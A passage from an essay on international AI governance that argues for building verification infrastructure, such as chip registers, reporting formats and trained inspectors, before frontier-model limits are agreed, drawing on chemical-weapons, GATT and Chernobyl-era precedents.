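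- Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), argued that rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international institutions made ambitious new bodies unrealistic. They preferred to strengthen the existing ones and coordinate them better.
- Trump opposes global rules because he thinks they could hold AI back.

The case for using existing bodies is strong for most applications of AI. Medical regulators can assess diagnostic software, and aviation regulators can assess software in aircraft. The case is weaker for the rule on frontier models. National regulators and testing institutes could handle the reports and tests, but no existing organisation has the mandate to check American and Chinese data centres. That gap matters only once there is a limit to check, so the advisory body's caution in 2024 was reasonable, though AI has advanced a great deal since then.

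Supporters of faster action can point to how long each step takes. An ISO standard on information technology takes 2.3 years on average, a treaty organisation about six, and secure meters on chips at least five and a half. These steps would take until 2040 if done one after another, but about six years if done at the same time. Even that may be too slow if AI Futures is right about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive.

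However, urgency does not make governments agree, and nobody can enforce a limit without a way to check it. Governments would do better to start early on the parts that take longest or that don't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. These include chip registers, a common format for reports, secure rooms for testing and the training of inspectors. They could decide the threshold and the penalties later.

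Earlier regimes have done this kind of preparation. A commission in The Hague trained chemical inspectors and wrote their procedures during the four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in the 1990s.

Preparation also lets governments act quickly after a disaster. In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. Governments turned much of the guidance into a treaty by September, which took effect in October. But the treaty only required countries to report accidents. A treaty on reactor safety took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports instead of on inspectors.
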